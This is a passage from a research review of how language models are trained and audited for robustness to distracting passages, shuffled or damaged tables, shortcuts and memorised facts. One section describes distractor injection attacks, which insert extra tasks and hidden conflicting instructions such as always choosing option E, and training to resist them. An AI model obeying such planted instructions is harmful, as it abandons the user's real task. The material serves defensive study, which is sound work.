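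| Treatment | Qwen3-4B, random | Qwen3-4B, hard | DeepSeek 8B, random | DeepSeek 8B, hard | Qwen3-30B, random | Qwen3-30B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 26.5 | 49.4 | 18.4 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| Prompt | 58.9 | 27.7 | 48.4 | 17.1 | 59.1 | 52.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 34.2 | 18.4 | 41.7 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 30.4 |
| Reward for answers | 53.4 | 27.4 | 49.9 | 36.1 | 59.8 | 51.4 |
| Reward for answers and RARE | 57.7 | 29.7 | 51.0 | 32.7 | 61.5 | 53.2 |

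Fine-tuning lowered all six averages, two of them by more than 20 points. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model already had. Reinforcement learning avoided most of this damage, but its gains on these datasets were modest except for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with hard distractors. That model averaged 56.3% without distractors, so the answer reward recovered nearly half of the drop caused by the misleading documents. Adding RARE improved on the answer reward alone in five of the six columns.

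Lee and colleagues report much larger gains over all eleven datasets, including a rise of 306% for the DeepSeek model with hard distractors and RARE. These gains are in the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest score. Most of the 306% rise comes from one set of customer-service tasks, on which the model's success rate rose from 0.8% to 7.2%. Its arithmetic mean rises from 26.8% to 42.4%, a gain of 58%. The reported 55% gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents appears to be an arithmetic error. The eleven scores give a harmonic mean of about 44.6%, not the reported 55.5%, so the gain is about 25%.

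The baselines for the Qwen models are also uncertain. On competition mathematics with random documents, untrained Qwen3-4B scored 60.0% in the initial benchmark results but 18.7% in the comparison of treatments, and Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference. Comparisons between treatments are therefore safer than comparisons with the initial benchmark results.

The experiments also included three forms of context engineering, which changes a model's input instead of its parameters. One method rewrites the prompt repeatedly, another keeps notes from earlier problems, and the third builds up a structured set of instructions. None helped much. The language models doing the rewriting could themselves be distracted, and sometimes discarded information the task required.

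The model trained with RARE scored higher than before on the tests without distractors, so learning to handle noise did not reduce its accuracy there. NoisyInstruct includes examples without distractors, which probably helped. The researchers report this comparison only for RARE, so the effects of fine-tuning and of the answer reward on these tests are unknown.

More importantly, the trained models all learned from NoisyInstruct, with no comparison model trained on the same questions without the distractors. Reinforcement learning on unaltered tables alone made Lei and colleagues' model more robust, so some of the gains here might have appeared without distractors in training.

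### Distractions that change with the model

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, compare training on distractions with ordinary reinforcement learning, but in mathematics. Their method trains one model in two roles. As the adversary, it writes a misleading hint for a problem. As the reasoner, it tries to solve the problem with the hint added. Each round has three steps:

1. The reasoner attempts the original problem eight times.
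2. The adversary writes two plausible but misleading hints.
3. The reasoner attempts the problem eight times with each hint.

The adversary's reward is the reasoner's success rate without the hint minus its success rate with it. If the reasoner solves the original problem seven times out of eight and the hinted version three times out of eight, the reward is 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.5. If it solves the original only once, the reward can't exceed 0.125, so the adversary gains little from problems that are already too hard. The reasoner receives its usual reward for correct answers, with or without hints.

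This is a form of worst-case training in which the model itself does the search. When a hint no longer works, the adversary stops receiving a reward for it and has to find another.

The main tests were seven sets of mathematics problems without hints. The table gives average scores in per cent. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran on unaltered problems with the same training budget.

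| Model | Before training | DAPO | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.7 | 60.1 | 63.9 |

Seirênes, which trains with hints, scored 4 to 6 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. Its advantage on Qwen3-4B narrows to 4.3 points against another variant of GRPO, which reached 53.7%. Extra attempts do not explain the advantage, because in a 40-hour comparison on identical hardware, DAPO with 24 attempts at each original problem finished below Seirênes, which used eight attempts without hints and sixteen with them.

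Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on fixed hints written in advance by either the model itself or the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Both sets helped, but less than hints that evolved during training. This is some of the most direct evidence that distractions should change as the model improves, although the experiment measured clean accuracy, not resistance to distraction.

The robustness tests used types of changes that were absent from training. On reworked mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy rose from 83.9% to 88.2%. On multiple-choice questions with distractors, Zhang and colleagues' measure of performance loss fell from 9.4 to 4.9 for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 19.0 to 16.2 for OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science. The measure stayed at about 3 for mathematics problems with irrelevant information, which most closely matched the training.

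The model was trained only on mathematics, so the MMLU result shows broad transfer. But these robustness tests do not include DAPO. The other trained models in the comparison used helpful hints, and their average losses were slightly larger than the untrained model's. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems might therefore still have produced part of the improvement.

The results of Seirênes on mathematics could count as evidence about passages or tables only if a version that alters them were tested. A mathematics problem states everything the model needs, so the model has no passage to search or table to read. The distractions also work differently, because a false hint about a calculation can lead the model to make a bad step, while a distractor in a passage gives it a second candidate answer.

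### Preference training against inserted tasks

Fine-tuning did much better in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where the distractor was a second task. The researchers added a competition mathematics problem, a coding problem, a logic puzzle, an arithmetic problem or a string of brackets to complete to the prompt. They also added a hidden instruction that conflicted with the real task, such as to always choose option E.

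For the training data, they inserted these tasks at varying positions in a broad set of prompts, much as AddSentDiverse varies where its sentence goes. Three strong models responded to each prompt, and a judge model sorted the responses into those that did the real task correctly and those that were wrong or distracted. After further filtering, about 5,100 good responses remained for fine-tuning.

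They also made about 1,500 pairs of a good and a bad response for direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a model to favour one response over another. Let c be the chosen response and d the distracted one, let π be the model in training and let π₀ be a fixed copy from before this stage. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β [ log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(d)/π₀(d)) ] )

where β is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, π and π₀ are the same, the quantity inside σ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. As the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the distracted one, the loss falls. If the quantity reaches 2, the loss is 0.13. Fine-tuning only shows the model good responses, while DPO also shows it what to avoid.

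The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores in per cent. The distracted scores are averages over mathematics, coding and logic tasks inserted in the middle of the prompt.

| Test | Clean, before | Clean, after both | Distracted, before | Distracted, after fine-tuning | Distracted, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 84.0 | 82.1 | 4.5 | 55.8 | 57.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.4 | 93.2 | 28.3 | 75.5 | 76.0 |
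| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.0 | 85.6 | 37.1 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 55.6 | 53.4 | 31.5 | 51.2 | 51.1 |
| JudgeLM (comparing two answers) | 71.2 | 69.2 | 5.8 | 54.1 | 57.3 |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the gain, and clean accuracy fell by no more than about 2 points. Adding preference training after fine-tuning raised scores by at most 3 more points. Preference training alone had almost no effect, raising the MMLU-Redux score with distractors only to 4.9%.

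The model's score on MMLU-Redux, the general-knowledge test, rose from 4.9% after preference training alone to 57.8%. In their summary of the result, Zhang and colleagues mistakenly give these figures as scores on AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems were one of the inserted distractors.

Gains on MMLU-Redux were similarly large for Qwen3-4B (from 13.7% to 60.6%) and a small Phi-4 model (from 7.2% to 55.1%). A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters improved only from 30.2% to 39.0%.

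All three kinds of inserted task in this test also appeared in training, so the scores show resistance to familiar changes. The test also did not include tasks at the end of the prompt, the most harmful position. Tasks placed there lowered accuracy by an average of 60.4% across the untrained models, compared with 52.5% for tasks in the middle.

Much of the original damage probably came from the hidden instruction rather than the effort of solving a second problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave untrained Qwen3-8B simple commands with no task attached, it scored only 1.6% on MMLU-Redux. The trained model may mainly have learned to ignore instructions in the wrong place. This is valuable for security, but a sentence about Jeff Dean's jersey number gives no instruction, so a model that refuses every inserted command could still take its answer from that sentence.

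The contrast with NoisyInstruct suggests that fine-tuning results depend on the responses a model imitates. Lee and colleagues trained models to give the answer and the useful reference. Zhang and colleagues selected full responses from strong reasoning models, keeping the clearest of those that stayed on task. The tasks and distractors also differed, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

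Zhang and colleagues give contradictory evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes models easier to distract. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one of which had additional reinforcement learning with checkable answers. They write that this version did better on clean questions and worse with distractors, but their table shows the opposite. For example, with an arithmetic task inserted, the version labelled as having the extra training scored 9.7% on MMLU and the other scored 0.7%. Swapping the column labels would make the table agree with the text, but as published the result supports neither conclusion.

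### The base model and the training data

The same training can have very different effects on different models, as the DeepSeek results above illustrate. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this for fine-tuning on tables in *What Really Matters for Table LLMs?*. They trained three base models of about 7 billion parameters (Mistral, OLMo and Phi), each separately on four published sets of table tasks, and tested the twelve resulting models on 16 benchmarks.

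They used a Shapley decomposition to separate the contributions of the base model and the training data. This method averages how much each factor improves the prediction of the scores when added first and when added second. The base model accounted for 81.6% of the variance in performance and the training data for 13.8%.

The training data mattered more on benchmarks whose own training examples it included, where scores rose sharply for every base model and ended up close together. For example, Mistral's score on FeTaQA, which asks for full-sentence answers about tables, rose from 20.0 to 38.7. On other benchmarks, scores after training mostly followed scores before it, with correlations generally between 0.7 and 0.9. Training also lowered some scores. The set that helped Mistral on FeTaQA reduced its accuracy on *INFOTABS* from 42.8% to 27.7%.

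The WTQ scores, in per cent, are less one-sided than the overall figures:

| Training data | Mistral | OLMo | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 19.4 | 29.7 |
| TableLlama | 23.8 | 6.7 | 46.3 |
| TableLLM | 32.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| TableBench | 37.4 | 34.0 | 34.6 |
| TableGPT | 25.5 | 16.4 | 30.0 |

The TableLlama data raised Phi's accuracy by 16.6 points and lowered OLMo's by 12.7. Across the twelve trained models, the choice of base model explains about 43% of the variance on WTQ and the training data about 22%. The remaining 35% depends on the pairing of model and data, so a training set that works on one model may fail on another.

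Deng and colleagues compared whole training sets rather than altered tables with unaltered ones, so their percentages do not measure the value of augmentation. They do show that testing augmentation on a single model is risky. LETA's gains averaged about 3 points on altered WTQ tables, far less than the differences between base models here. Before any table training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.3% on WTQ in Lei and colleagues' tests, 11 points above the best of these twelve models, although the prompts differed. A developer might gain more from a newer base model than from altered training tables, at least in accuracy on unaltered tables.

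## Audits of what models still depend on

A training experiment compares models trained on different data, while an audit changes only the test given to a finished model. An audit can therefore measure how much the model still depends on a shortcut, even when its training data are secret, but it can't show where the dependence came from. If a model does worse on shuffled tables, the cause could be its pretraining, its later training on tables or the way tables are written out as text in its input.

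### Comparing questions where a shortcut works and where it fails

One kind of audit needs no altered passages. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) divided SQuAD's validation questions into two groups by whether a known shortcut would help, then compared a model's exact-match scores on the groups. For one shortcut, they counted the words between the answer and the nearest word from the question. A model that picks answers close to words from the question should score higher when this distance is short than when it is long.

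To allow for chance, they drew 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group and found the range containing the middle 95% of each group's scores. They measured dependence as the gap between the two ranges, or 0 if the ranges overlap. For example, if the weaker group scores between 68% and 72% and the stronger group between 80% and 84%, the dependence is 80 − 72 = 8 points.

Some questions are harder for everybody, so Mikula and colleagues measured the same gap in the answers of SQuAD's human annotators. The gap for answer length was 13.6 points for people and 12.5 for BERT, which gives no sign of a shortcut. The gap for distance to question words was 0.3 points for people, 8.6 for BERT and 4.8 for the larger RoBERTa.

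They then retrained BERT with three methods meant to remove a chosen shortcut:

- **Resampling** repeats training questions from the smaller group until both groups are the same size.
- **LearnedMixin** trains BERT alongside a second model that relies on the shortcut, so that BERT learns mainly from what the second model gets wrong.
- **Confidence regularisation** trains BERT to copy another model's predictions, but with less confidence on questions the shortcut could solve.

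None of these adds altered passages. Resampling comes closest, because it also makes the shortcut less reliable in the training data. The table averages the results over six shortcuts, each targeted in a separate run. The last column is the average change in F1 on AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

| Training | Dependence, in points | Exact match on the weaker group | Change on other datasets |
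|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.7 | 75.1% | – |
| Resampling | 2.9 | 74.4% | −0.5 |
| LearnedMixin | 2.3 | 71.6% | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 76.1% | +2.3 |

Confidence regularisation raised scores on other datasets but barely reduced models' dependence on shortcuts. When it targeted the distance to question words, dependence on that shortcut even rose, from 8.6 to 9.7, while F1 on the other datasets rose by an average of 2.8 points. Dropping the shortcut therefore can't explain the higher scores. The method that most reduced dependence lowered scores on the other datasets.

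The reductions in dependence are also less impressive than they look. Resampling and LearnedMixin lowered the average score on the weaker group, so the gap narrowed only because the stronger group's score fell more. Most of LearnedMixin's reduction came from answer length, where BERT's gap was no larger than people's. Excluding answer length from the average, dependence is 3.1 points after ordinary training, 2.1 after resampling, 2.6 after LearnedMixin and 3.3 after confidence regularisation.

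Mikula and colleagues also audited a RoBERTa-Large model trained on AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a model. Its dependence on the distance to question words was 1.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the version trained on SQuAD. But it scored 80.1% on the weaker group, compared with 82.4% for the SQuAD version, so here too the gap narrowed because accuracy fell more on the stronger group.

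### Whether tests on other datasets reveal shortcuts

Researchers often treat a higher score on an out-of-distribution test as a sign that a model relies less on shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether this holds for models trained on SQuAD, including five of the most downloaded ones. They ranked the models by their scores on each dataset, and again by how much accuracy they lost on SQuAD questions where a shortcut doesn't work, averaged over five shortcuts.

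They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. They also trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset in turn and measured its loss on the same SQuAD shortcuts.

| Dataset | τ with the shortcut ranking, as a test | Accuracy lost without the shortcuts, after training on it |
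|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

(A second table in the paper gives slightly higher correlations for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, 0.87 and 0.78.)

Scores on Natural Questions and SearchQA are very weak indicators of shortcut use, much weaker than scores on SQuAD itself. This fits the puzzling result for confidence regularisation, whose largest gains, of 3.9 to 7.5 points, were on Natural Questions. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA depended on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD (last column), so the same shortcuts probably work in those datasets too. A model could then raise its score on another dataset by using a shortcut more, which may be one reason that such tests can miss shortcuts.

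TriviaQA was nevertheless the best test of shortcut use, and Štefánik and colleagues found no clear relation between how well a dataset tests for shortcut use and how useful it is for training. Much of the agreement between higher scores and less dependence on shortcuts may reflect general ability, since SQuAD alone gives a τ of 0.70 and stronger models tend to do better on both measures. The correlations don't show that a training method that raises TriviaQA scores, such as Maharana and Bansal's policy search, also reduces shortcut use. Showing this would require measuring shortcut use before and after training.

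### The worst order for a table

For tables, an auditor can look for the order that lowers a model's score the most, as Dong and colleagues did on WTQ. Qwen2.5-14B, whose scores appeared earlier, also scored lower under this test. The table compares it with four other models on the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Model | Original order | One random order | Worst of 20 random orders | Worst order found by a search |
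|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| TableLLM-8B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

TableLLM-8B was specially trained on table questions, but it lost about half its score under the search, as did Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On TAT-QA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct similarly fell from 0.49 to 0.28 after one random reordering and to 0.20 under the search.

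The search on the three open models uses gradients, which require a quantity that can change by small steps. An ordering can't, so Dong and colleagues replace it with a blend of orderings. They represent the blend as a grid D in which entry (i, j) says how much of row j goes to position i, and every row and column of the grid adds up to 1. With one grid for the table's rows and another for its columns, the search maximises

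L − λ [H(D_rows) + H(D_columns)], where H(D) = −Σ Dᵢⱼ log Dᵢⱼ

L is the model's loss on the correct answer, λ is a constant, and H measures how far a grid is from a single ordering. For two rows, H is 1.39 for an even blend of both orders, 0.65 for a 90–10 blend and 0 for a single ordering. After 20 steps, a matching algorithm picks the single ordering closest to the grid. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 don't expose their gradients, so their results in the last column come from a simpler search that keeps and recombines the most harmful orderings found so far.

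Moving columns lowered the score more than moving rows. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the search brought the score down to 0.35 by moving only rows, 0.31 by moving only columns and 0.22 by moving both. Dong and colleagues suggest that moving a row keeps its cells in the same order, while moving a column changes the order within every row. A developer who shuffles only rows in the training data would therefore leave out the more harmful change.

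Even shuffling both rows and columns at random during training would probably not eliminate the drop in accuracy from reordering. Random shuffling lowers the average loss over orderings, so it should mainly reduce the drop from a typical reordering. The WTQ tables in this test average 10 rows and 5 columns, and a table of that size has about 435 million possible orderings. If one ordering in a thousand makes a model answer wrongly on a particular table, 16 randomly shuffled copies of that table have a 1.6% chance of including such an ordering.

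After Yang and colleagues trained TAPAS on 16 shuffled versions of each table, a new shuffle still switched 7.0% of its predictions between right and wrong, so the model had not learned to ignore order completely. An attacker could search for orderings that cause such switches. ROBUT and Lei and colleagues' tests used random shuffles, so they do not measure this risk either.

Dong and colleagues propose training on the worst orderings but do not try it. They also do not report testing a model trained on shuffled tables. Their search takes about 10 seconds per question on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, one pass over WTQ's training questions would take about 39 hours, and the developer would have to repeat it as the model changed.

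### Tables that contradict what a model remembers

Some models rely on their memory of a subject when they should be reading the table. Wang and Liu (2026) tested for this in *The Table Says Otherwise*, using two versions of a football database. One version holds real facts. In the other, they swapped facts that a model might know, such as national capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenships, but kept the links between tables intact. They asked models the same 214 questions about each version without telling them which version it was.

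The questions have three levels: looking up a value in one table, following links between tables, and combining several tables by date, count or comparison. GPT-4o graded both the answer and a short explanation. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of the ten models on the real database and then on the altered one.

| Model | One table | Linked tables | Dates, counts and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
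| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100.0 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 91.8 → 86.9 | 74.7 → 43.0 | 45.9 → 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 |

The better models read a single altered cell almost perfectly but lost accuracy when they had to follow links. Only GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy gap between original and altered data grew from each level of difficulty to the next, although Wang and Liu write that the gap grows with difficulty. For seven of the ten models, the gap was smaller at the third level than at the second. These models were already less accurate at the third level, so their accuracy had less room to fall. The third-level questions also rely more on transfer and match records, which Wang and Liu did not change.

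Stronger models generally had smaller gaps. Averaged over all questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 24.8 points, Qwen3.5-9B 11.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 3.7. At the third level, Gemini's 5.4-point gap is four questions out of 74. All ten models are small or low-cost versions, so the results don't show how the largest models of 2026 would do.

The gap is an imperfect measure of memory overriding the table. Part of it could come from memory helping on the real database, where a model that misreads a table can still give the right answer from memory. Wang and Liu read the explanations for changed answers and found many that appealed to real-world facts, but they did not count how often a wrong answer matched the real one or ask the questions without any tables.

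Having a model write a database query can keep its memorised facts out of the answer. *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning* (Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about athletes' medals, such as the age at which Michael Phelps won his most recent Olympic silver. It compared 578 questions about real records with 699 about altered ones. In one set-up, the model read the table and reasoned step by step. In the other, it saw only the names of the tables and columns and wrote an SQL query, and the database computed the answer.

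| Model and method | Real records | Altered records | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the table | 69.9% | 48.5% | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o, writing SQL | 71.6% | 68.7% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reading the table | 66.5% | 55.8% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, writing SQL | 65.3% | 65.1% | 0.2 |

The SQL prompts included solved examples chosen to resemble each question. These examples alone don't explain the narrower gap, because GPT-4o still lost 17.2 points when it read the table with similarly chosen examples. The SQL scores were almost the same on both sets of questions, which suggests that the altered set was about as difficult as the other, even though the two sets are not matched pairs.

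SQL narrows the gap because the model never sees the table's values, such as medals or dates, and so cannot replace them with remembered ones. Memory can affect only how it writes the query. TableFormer handles shuffled rows similarly, by withholding the misleading information from the model. Using SQL did not make GPT-4o or Gemini more likely to rely on a table that they read directly. The queries can also be wrong, and Kulkarni and colleagues found some that returned a single row when the question had several answers.

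### Memorised tables in WikiTableQuestions

WTQ is especially exposed to contamination, the presence of test material in training data, because its tables come from Wikipedia, which is usually part of language models' pretraining data. Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering* that the problem remains unresolved for WTQ.

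The audit covered twelve open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, released between July 2023 and April 2024. The six large models have more than 40 billion parameters and the six small ones fewer than 10 billion. The table gives average exact-match scores on WikiTableQuestions (WTQ). In the last two rows, an answer counts as correct if it gives the new value.

| What the model received | Large models | Small models |
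|---|---|---|
| The original table | 36% | 25% |
| No table | 6% | 2% |
| The table with the answer removed | 7% | 3% |
| The table with the answer replaced by a plausible value | 21% | 14% |
| The table with the answer replaced by a random string | 14% | 10% |

Without a table, the large models still answered 6% of WTQ questions correctly, compared with 1% on TAT-QA's financial tables. Up to a sixth of their WTQ score could therefore come from memory. Some of those correct answers could also be lucky guesses, because WTQ answers are often small numbers. Scores without a table were 0% on SciTab, a set of scientific claims. But SciTab is a classification task, where guesses should sometimes be right, so a score of exactly 0 probably has more to do with how the models responded than with what they remembered.

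The replacement tests suggest a greater dependence on memory, but they can mark correct answers as wrong. If a question asks for the highest attendance and a script replaces that figure with a lower one, another row may now hold the highest attendance, and a model that reads the altered table correctly is marked wrong. The tests are also small, with 204 questions for the first two rows of the table and 141 for the others.

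Contamination can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a model answers 36 of 100 questions correctly, 6 from memory and 30 by reading the table. After the rows are shuffled, it answers only 20 of those 30 correctly, but it still gets the 6 from memory right because they don't depend on row order. Its robustness accuracy, the share of its correct answers that stay correct, is 26 out of 36, or 72%. For the questions it answered by reading, the figure is 20 out of 30, or 67%.

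Training gains on WTQ are hard to interpret for the same reason. If a model scores higher after training on altered tables, it may be reading the tables better, or it may have become more likely to answer from memory. Shuffled test tables can't separate these explanations, since the remembered answer is still correct. Tests that change the answer can separate them, as can questions about tables created after the model was trained. Bhandari and colleagues did not test any model before and after training on altered tables, so it is unknown how much this affects augmentation studies.

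### Damaged tables

The tables in the previous audits were intact, but tables copied from scanned documents or web pages often contain mistakes. Dutta and colleagues tested nine kinds of damage on 506 versions of WTQ tables, including confused characters ("5" for "S"), merged rows, and columns that had slipped down. They kept only damage that affected how a reader would work out the answer, so the losses they report exclude mistakes irrelevant to the question.

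Models trained specifically on tables did worst. TableGPT2-7B fell from 47.0% to 10.8%, and TableLLM-7B from 34.8% to 7.8%. A prompt warning that the table might be damaged raised accuracy on damaged tables from 65.0% to 74.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 78.9% to 84.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models received the table as text and could run code. Some of their errors therefore came from treating damaged tables as sound, since they could repair more of the damage when warned.

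The warning helped little when columns had slipped down. GPT-5.4's accuracy stayed at 36.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from 52.5% to 57.4%. When rows had shifted sideways, Opus answered every question correctly with or without the warning.

Training on damaged tables had uneven effects. After fine-tuning, Gemma-3-4B's score rose from 50% to 95% on tables with stray characters and from 36.4% to 67.3% on tables with rows shifted sideways. On tables with columns that had slipped down, it fell from 66.7% to 33.3%, even though the model had seen every kind of damage in training. The test had only about a hundred damaged tables across all nine kinds of damage, so a few answers could account for some of these changes.

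A model may also miss errors because of where they appear in a table. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave three models tables with missing values, wrong values and inconsistent formats, and asked them to list the rows whose errors could affect the answer. They then moved those rows to different places without changing the table's contents. The accompanying table shows how often a model found all of these rows in a single response.

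| Model | Flawed rows near the top | Flawed rows near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% |

Spreading out the flawed rows instead of grouping them lowered the rate by 8 to 16 points. The measure does not penalise a model for also listing sound rows, so it reflects missed rows but not false alarms.

Models had difficulty handling errors in tables as well as finding them. Zhang and colleagues tested 154 questions on the original tables, on versions in which they had marked every relevant error, and on versions that people had already repaired. Marking the errors made little clear difference to the answers. When the models could run code, their accuracy was 39 to 59 points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones. Even when an error is marked, a model still has to work out the right value or decide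 to leave the row out.

Zhang and colleagues also used shuffling without any training. A model inspects five shuffled copies of a table and lists the possible errors in each. A second stage then checks the combined list, makes repairs and answers the question. Across five models, accuracy was 3.8 to 18.5 points higher than when the model worked from the original order with code, though the gain was statistically clear for only four. The gain comes partly from the second stage's detailed instructions for repairing errors. With the lists held fixed, those instructions raised Qwen Plus's accuracy by 6.4 points over more general guidance. The procedure also needs five extra inspections for every question, which a model trained to ignore row order would not need.
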